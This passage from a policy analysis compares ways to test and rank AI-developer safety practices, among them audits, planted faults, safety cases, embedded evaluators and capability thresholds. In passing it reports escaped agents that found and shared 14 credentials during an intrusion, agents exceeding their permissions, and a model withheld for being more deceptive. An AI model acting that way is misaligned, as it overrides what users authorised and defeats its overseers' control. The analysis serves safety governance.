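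The main AI laws have review clauses, but these don't make adoption provisional. Article 112 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires the European Commission to report on the regulation every four years and to check its lists of banned and high-risk uses more often. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether lawmakers should update definitions such as "frontier developer". These clauses help the laws keep up with technology, but neither one ends a practice that fails or requires a test of whether safety frameworks reduce accidents.

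A stronger version for Illinois would end the audit requirement after, say, four years unless the legislature renewed it, and would require a state agency to publish an evaluation after three. Four years would give auditors a reason to train staff, and legislators would have the evaluation before they voted on renewal.

### Starting at different times

All large developers in Illinois will begin audits at the same time, so there will be no similar companies without audits to compare them with. Comparing states won't help either, because the same developers operate in all of them. The state could instead randomly choose half the developers to start in 2028 and have the rest start in 2029. Researchers could then compare the two groups during 2028, as Marsteller and colleagues did with hospitals.

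A trial could reasonably leave some developers without an audit for a year, since there are few qualified auditors and some companies may have to wait anyway. Drawing lots is a fair way to decide which ones. California's workplace inspectors were able to run a convincing trial because they couldn't visit every firm either.

A comparison across about a dozen developers could detect only very large effects. A developer could learn more by introducing a practice to some of its teams before others. Suppose 40 teams use AI agents, and each averages four incidents a year in which an agent exceeds its permissions. The company draws lots, and 20 teams start a new near-miss scheme while the others wait. If the scheme reduces these incidents by 30%, the company would expect about 56 in the first group and 80 in the second over a year. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time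 in 25, assuming the incidents are independent. If a few teams have most of the incidents, the company would need a longer trial.

Staggering adoption across teams doesn't work for every practice. An auditor examines the whole company, and people on different teams talk to each other, so some of the benefit may spread to teams that are still waiting. That would make the practice look less effective than it is.

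### What to count instead of catastrophes

Catastrophes are too rare to count, so any test needs a substitute measure. The cancer drugs show how badly a substitute can mislead, since most had shrunk tumours but fewer than half turned out to help patients live longer or better. A good substitute is an event that happens often, is a step on the way to a serious accident, and can be measured without relying on the honesty of people who benefit from a good result.

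Several things at an AI developer come close:

- Agents that exceed their permissions. Software can count these from logs, so the figure won't rise just because staff have become more willing to report.
- Fixes. A regulator can check what share of reported problems the developer has fixed, and whether the same problem comes back.
- Drills. An outsider can time how long the security team takes to shut down a misbehaving agent when nobody has warned them.
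- Other safety work. If a developer spends fewer hours testing its models after a clean audit, the audit may be creating false assurance.

None of these measures has a proven link to catastrophes. Regulators could look for one by checking whether developers that had serious incidents had scored worse beforehand. That would take years with so few companies, but regulators can start collecting the data now. They should also expect companies to improve whatever regulators measure, including in ways that don't make anyone safer, so changing some of the measures from year to year would be sensible.

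### Planting faults

An evaluator can test an audit by planting problems and counting how many the auditors find. Investigators have tested screening at American airports this way, and ABC News reported in 2015 that they got banned items through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those results were much more informative than the number of weapons screeners had found, because nobody knew how many others they had missed.

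At an AI developer, the planted fault might be a record of a skipped safety test, or an agent account with more access than is documented. If auditors found seven of ten planted faults, the best estimate would be that they catch 70% of such problems, although the true figure could be from about 35% to 93%. If they found none, they probably catch fewer than about a quarter.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real problems remain. If the same auditors found 14 real problems, and real ones are as hard to find as planted ones, there were probably about 20 in all, so about six remain. But real problems may be harder to find, because someone has to think of a fault before planting it, and some of the worst failures will be ones that nobody thought of.

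Faults planted to test auditors must not create a real danger, so an evaluator might put them in a copy of the company's records or in an isolated system. Someone at the company has to know about the faults and might warn the auditors. A legislature would probably have to authorise the test, since a company could otherwise get into trouble for giving false records to an auditor that the law requires it to hire.

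### Deciding in advance what would end it

A stopping rule specifies before a trial begins which results will end it. Without one, supporters of a practice can explain away any failure or ask for another year. Zeitler and colleagues want Medicare to set its criteria for success and its timetable at the beginning, partly because companies are reluctant to fund research when they don't know how long it will last or what would count as success.

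A rule for withdrawing a practice has to allow for bad luck. Suppose a regulator plants ten faults a year and ends the audit requirement if auditors find three or fewer. If auditors really catch half of all faults, they would still fail this test about 17% of the time. Waiting for two failures in a row would delay withdrawal by at least a year, but the regulator would then end the requirement for these auditors only about 3% of the time in the first two years. If auditors catch only a fifth of faults, the regulator would end it about 77% of the time over the same period.

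A regulator could add a rule for ending the trial early if the practice does harm, for example if developers cut their own testing after clean reports. It could also decide what would make the practice permanent, so that a successful trial doesn't stay provisional for 12 years. If there are no test results by the deadline, the requirement should end unless the regulator publicly explains the delay.

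Neither the developer nor the auditor should decide whether to keep the practice, because both have money at stake. The agency that ordered the trial may also be reluctant to admit a failure. A legislature could reduce this problem by having a separate body, such as the state's own audit office, publish the results before anyone decides.

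## How do the main candidate practices compare?

Few developers could start all eight practices at once and do them well, so companies and governments need a way to rank them. Seven criteria cover most of what matters. Three concern whether a practice is likely to work at an AI developer: how plausible its mechanism is, how strong the evidence is in the industry it comes from, and how well it fits an AI company. The other four concern how bad a wrong choice would be: the practice's cost (including staff attention), how easily people can drop it, how soon a test could show that it doesn't work, and how much harm it does if it fails. Scores run from 0 to 3, and higher is always better, so a low-cost practice gets a 3 for cost.

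| Criterion | A score of 0 means | A score of 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Nobody can explain how the practice would prevent an accident | The steps are few, and each has evidence behind it |
| Home evidence | There is no record, or good studies found no benefit | Several controlled studies found less harm |
| Fit | The practice depends on something that AI developers lack | It should work much as it does in its home industry |
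| Cost | It ties up much of the safety staff or holds up most research | It takes a few people a few hours a month |
| Reversibility | Laws, contracts and a whole profession depend on it | It ends by itself, or a manager can end it within a week |
| Testability | Nobody would learn anything for years | A fair comparison could show fewer real incidents within a year or two |
| Harm if it fails | People would probably drop precautions that work | It would waste some time and do nothing worse |

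The scores below are judgements, and someone who knows banking or nuclear power well could reasonably change many of them by a point. They apply to each practice in the form AI developers are adopting in late 2026.

| Practice | Mechanism | Home evidence | Fit | Cost | Reversibility | Testability | Harm if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
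| Internal reporting channels | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Safety cases | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Embedded evaluators | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability thresholds | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Structured hazard analysis | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety-culture programmes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The practices differ little in the strength of the evidence from fields that already use them. Seven have a long history in some field, but little research has compared accidents with and without them. The evidence for audits is slightly stronger because California's random safety inspections, which resemble audits, reduced injuries.

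### Reports from staff and from software

Incident reporting gets a 2 for its mechanism because five steps must all succeed for a near miss to help prevent an accident. Its highest score is for testability, because a developer can start a scheme in some teams before others and count how often AI agents exceed their permissions.

Monitoring software can also detect events that no employee reports. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company's monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company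 expects them to pause the work. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The extra computing is expensive, but the system relies more on machines than on safety staff, who are harder to replace.

An internal reporting channel needs the fewest resources of the eight practices, little more than a mailbox, someone to read it and a regular report to the directors. Its weakness is that managers may not act on a warning. Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a Turkish newspaper article, relays a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who emailed senior managers to warn that nobody was watching the newest models closely enough during tests. Managers told staff to run the tests as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the two employees said the company added no safeguards.

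If that account is right, the two employees noticed a problem and reported it, and a channel leading to the same managers would have changed nothing. Illinois will require companies to share reports with their directors, which may help. Staff also have to believe that they can report safely. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings expose the risks of self-policing. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he isn't neutral, but employees who come to share his view will stop using the channel even if he is wrong.

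### What auditors can learn from other industries

Brundage and colleagues' plan for auditing frontier developers draws on several older fields, which they present as both examples to follow and sources of warnings.

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets without leaking them. But auditors can still miss or tolerate enormous problems, as they did at Enron and Wirecard before both companies collapsed in accounting scandals. Brundage and colleagues blame such failures partly on audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Reforms after Enron reduced the conflicts of interest but didn't end them. An auditor of frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen possible clients, so the problem could be worse.

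Accountants also face what Brundage and colleagues call an expectations gap. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, while auditors see their role as much more modest. An AI audit could mislead people in the same way. Under the proposal, auditors would state which of the four levels of assurance each audit provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second-lowest for the companies closest to the state of the art. The public is unlikely to know the difference between levels one and four, which is why audits get only a 1 for harm if they fail.

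The 737 MAX is a warning about self-certification, since Boeing did much of the safety checking itself. Penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems, is a more hopeful example. The testers look for unexpected weaknesses instead of working through a checklist, and they often help the company fix what they find. An AI auditor could work the same way, and planting faults for the auditor to find would show how well it does.

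Some evidence already supports two steps of the mechanism, that outsiders find problems and that developers fix them. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes identified safety issues in models before release, which the developers then addressed. But the institutes were testing models, not checking a whole company's conduct, and the companies did not hire them. The closest example of a check on a whole company's conduct is METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at their lowest level.

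Proposed remedies for conflicts of interest include standard contracts, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and other ways of paying for audits. Another proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an audit firm's accreditation.

Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that might carry out audits or benefit from them, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, a product-testing company. That work also means they know the subject well. Their paper is a good guide to designing an audit, but it doesn't measure how much audits reduce risk.

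Audits score low on fit mainly because there are few standards to audit against. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Good standards from that body would raise the score, although the audited companies would have helped write them.

### Safety cases move into training

British regulators formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl and colleagues brought the idea to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They defined development broadly, to include designing, training and fine-tuning. Feakins and colleagues found that later work mostly narrowed the focus to whether a finished model is safe to release.

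Feakins and colleagues would start much earlier. They would have the developer list the hazards, try to remove each one, reduce those it can't remove, and record what remains. A named person would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. British safety regulators' rule for this decision is that a company must keep reducing a risk until the effort of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

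Feakins and colleagues also sketch what a better safety case for a frontier model might look like. The main claim is that the system doesn't lead to a catastrophe. Below it are two dangerous events: the model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it deceives its developers about its aims. For each event, the developer has to show the steps it took during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each. The sketch is only an illustration, and they admit that the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements don't yet exist for frontier AI.

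Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks safety cases make people reason badly and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence from the start of development. Both could be right, since a company that writes the argument first and looks for support afterwards will have the problem Greenblatt describes.

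On 28 September 2026 OpenAI moved closer to the older method with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

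Much of the proposal is specific enough for an outsider to check:

- Several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Those responsible for the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.
- If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time, training pauses automatically.
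- The company keeps records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter later.
- Staff track whether models can tell that they are being tested, and set limits that block further work.

The last two items come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, which also notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not a model's use inside the company or its release. This gap is almost the reverse of the one Feakins and colleagues found, and a safety case in their sense would cover both.

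In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and that these and other requirements were slowing releases. A requirement that delays a profitable product is probably more than paperwork. But this is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't show whether any safety case uncovered a danger that staff would otherwise have missed. If performance reviews tie a manager's bonus to a safety case, the manager has a reason to take it seriously and also a reason to make it look convincing.

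The Nimrod safety case failed partly because nobody checked it against the aircraft, a mistake AI developers can avoid with little effort. An outsider could pick 20 factual claims at random, such as "this test environment has no internet connection", and check them against the running system. If one claim in ten were wrong, a sample of 20 would include at least one error about 88% of the time. Safety cases get a 2 for testability because their claims can be checked this way, although such checks can't show that the argument as a whole is sound.

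### Evaluators with a desk

The early experience with embedded evaluators is mostly about terms of access, because the first teams started only in October and November 2026. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI shows what they could add. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, Apollo will assess four claims:

- Training didn't reward models for undermining their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke such behaviour.
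- Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model were planning it, its reasoning would give it away.

These claims could serve as steps in a safety case, and OpenAI describes the assessments as complementing its own. Having an outside team try to disprove each claim in a company's argument is a good way to counter the bias of writers who wanted to believe it.

Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask for removals because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. These terms reduce the risk of false assurance, but many people will still take the presence of outsiders as approval, so embedded evaluators get a 1 for harm. The other three organisations are METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner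 workings of models. Thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but says the access falls short of what Sam Altman promised.

The best early sign that this kind of access is useful comes from a related exercise. After OpenAI began a campaign to find weaknesses in its research systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. As with penetration testing, how useful this was depends on whether OpenAI fixes them and how many its own staff would have found anyway.

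Embedded evaluators score 3 for reversibility because their placements have fixed end dates. They score 1 for cost because they need time from the staff who know most about the models, and few outsiders can do the job.

### Thresholds, hazard analysis and culture

Capability thresholds work most directly, because outsiders can't misuse a dangerous ability if the developer finds it and holds the model back. Such rules can also be very disruptive. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the company's Critical level for hacking ability. It paused some training for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold and tightened its research systems. Help Net Security reports that this involved substantial engineering work and significant delays. The pause probably interrupted some safety research too, because OpenAI prioritized moving that work to the secured systems.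 But the company was also reacting to the Hugging Face incident, so the threshold was not the only cause of these measures or the delays.

A threshold also needs a good measurement. On 1 December OpenAI proposed common limits for the industry, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article, reports that the company admits the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a policy's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed warnings let harm build up unnoticed.

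A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised. A rule based only on capabilities might not have prevented the release.

Thresholds are easy to change in some respects, since each company writes its own. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices match Californian and European law, but it still bases its decisions on its own policy. A company could therefore weaken its thresholds much more easily than it could stop publishing a framework.

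Structured hazard analysis has had less attention from legislators, but researchers have tried it on machine learning. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Rismani and colleagues on two established methods. One, FMEA, lists how each part of a system can fail and what would follow. The other, STPA, is used to find unsafe decisions by the people and machines that control the system. Both revealed hazards in machine-learning systems, but they had to be supplemented with continuous monitoring after release. Finding hazards is the first step in preventing accidents, but doesn't prevent them by itself.

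These methods suit the equipment around a model better than the model itself, whose parts engineers don't understand well. Much of what went wrong in July 2026 involved that equipment. Sözcü reports that one of the escaped agents found 14 credentials that could give access to Hugging Face and passed them to other agents. A team going through the system part by part might have asked what an agent could do with stolen credentials, though this is easy to say in hindsight.

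Culture programmes have the weakest case. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that its governance encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while companies formally complied with the rules. The study is good evidence that a bad culture is dangerous, but it doesn't show that surveys and training produce a good one.

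### What experts agree on

Going by surveys of experts, some of these practices would rank higher. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 92 specialists 50 statements about what the companies trying to build human-level AI should do, and 51 replied. On average they agreed with every statement, and 98% agreed that these companies should have outside parties audit their models and should test for dangerous abilities. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures. Incident reporting, pre-release outside audits and pre-release risk assessments ranked highest. Romanosky and colleagues ran a smaller survey of 24 American experts in 2026.

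This agreement is weak evidence that the practices work. The experts hadn't seen what happens when frontier developers adopt them, because hardly any developers had done so at the time of the first two surveys. They have mostly read the same accounts of aviation and nuclear power, so 51 similar answers may amount to only a few independent opinions. The field is also small, and two of the people who ran the 2023 survey later helped write the proposal for more audits.

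People who agree with all 50 statements give little help in choosing between them. If experts would endorse 98% of useful practices and 95% of useless ones, learning that they endorse a particular practice should raise someone's confidence that it works from 50% to only about 51%. Doctors once agreed just as firmly about suppressing extra heartbeats after a heart attack, but some of the drugs they used turned out to increase deaths.

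The surveys are more useful as evidence about feasibility and staff acceptance. A security engineer can judge fairly well whether a measure is technically feasible, and near-unanimous support suggests that a company's own specialists won't resist it. If 40% of experts had rejected a practice, that would be a good reason to ask why. Expert agreement doesn't count toward the scores above.

### Two ways to combine the scores

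The simplest way to compare the practices is to add up each one's scores. With equal weights, a culture programme gets 11 points, and audits, safety cases and capability thresholds get 10 each. The culture programme scores well mainly because it is cheap and easy to cancel, and neither of these is a reason to adopt it.

A weighted sum can reduce this problem by giving some criteria more weight. Mechanism and fit largely determine *r*, the share of the risk that a practice removes, and testability determines how long a mistake lasts. Doubling the weight of these three criteria gives a maximum score of 30.

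The other method first sets minimum scores, for example 2 for mechanism and 1 for everything else. It then ranks the practices that pass by the same weighted sum.

| Practice | Equal weights (max. 21) | Weighted sum (max. 30) | Weighted sum, cost doubled (max. 33) | Rank after minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reporting | 13 | 20 | 22 | 1 |
| Structured hazard analysis | 13 | 19 | 20 | 2 |
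| Internal reporting channels | 13 | 18 | 21 | Joint 3 |
| Embedded evaluators | 12 | 18 | 19 | Joint 3 |
| Capability thresholds | 10 | 17 | 17 | Out (cost) |
| Independent audits | 10 | 15 | 16 | Joint 5 |
| Safety cases | 10 | 15 | 16 | Joint 5 |
| Safety-culture programmes | 11 | 14 | 16 | Out (mechanism) |

Capability thresholds change rank the most. They come fifth in the weighted sum, but the minimum score for cost excludes them. That exclusion is hard to defend, because thresholds are meant to cause delays. If cost covered only safety staff's time, and not research delays, thresholds might score 1 for cost. They would then pass the minimum and tie for third with 18 points. The minimum for mechanism is easier to defend, because low cost can't make up for a practice having no effect.

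Doubling the weight on cost helps internal reporting channels most, moving them from joint third to second, ahead of hazard analysis. A developer with a small safety team might well use that weighting, while one that has the money to hire more staff has less reason to.

Culture programmes also tie with audits and safety cases when cost counts double. Small differences in the totals mean little, though, because a one-point change in a double-weighted score moves the total by two. Incident reporting ranks first or joint first under every method, but the totals can't establish much more than that.

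### What to adopt now, test or hold back

The scores leave out how much harm a practice might prevent and whether that harm is reversible, so the final sorting doesn't follow the totals exactly. The first group contains practices that have a plausible mechanism and would lose little if they proved useless. The second contains plausible practices that could waste scarce staff or mislead people, provided a test could expose the problem, and all other practices should wait.

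Incident reporting and internal channels belong in the first group. Courts sometimes expect cheap precautions like these even when they aren't customary. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio. Most tugs lacked one, but the court reasoned that a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knew that radios worked.

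Capability thresholds belong in this group as an exception, because they guard irreversible steps such as publishing a model's weights. The exception covers only thresholds for specific dangers, such as expert help with biological weapons.

| Practice | Decision | What would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Adopt now | Down, if reports go unanswered or teams with a scheme have as many incidents as teams without one |
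| Internal reporting channels | Adopt now | Down, if the company punishes people who use them; an outside body should then receive the reports |
| Capability thresholds | Adopt now, for specific dangers | Down, if different testers keep reaching opposite conclusions about the same model, or attackers easily beat the safeguards |
| Structured hazard analysis | Adopt with a test | Up, if teams using the method predict more past failures than equally skilled engineers without it |
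| Embedded evaluators | Adopt with a test | Up, if they find serious problems that staff had missed and the company fixes them; down, if redactions hide most findings |
| Independent audits | Adopt with a test | Up, if auditors find most planted faults; down, if developers cut their own testing after a clean report |
| Safety cases | Adopt with a test | Up, if spot checks find few false claims and some cases stop a training run; down, if no reviewer ever uses the veto |
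| Safety-culture programmes | Hold back | Up, if a trial that counts incidents, not attitudes, finds fewer of them in teams that took part |

A reviewer who never uses a veto might be seeing only good safety cases, so a developer that goes several years without a veto should look more closely before dropping the practice. The same applies to an embedded evaluator who finds no problems.

Even while delaying a culture programme, managers can protect people who raise problems and give the head of safety the power to delay a release. They should wait before spending staff time on company-wide training and surveys, and governments should wait before requiring them.

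Legislators should set a higher bar than companies for adopting practices in the second group. A developer can try a safety case on one training run and stop if it learns nothing, but a law would apply to every developer at once. Illinois has already chosen to require audits, so the useful step there is to test them from the first year. A developer that has time for only one pilot should probably start with hazard analysis, because testing it on an old system's plans could give an answer within a few weeks. It should not use the system behind the Hugging Face incident, because most engineers will have read about what went wrong.
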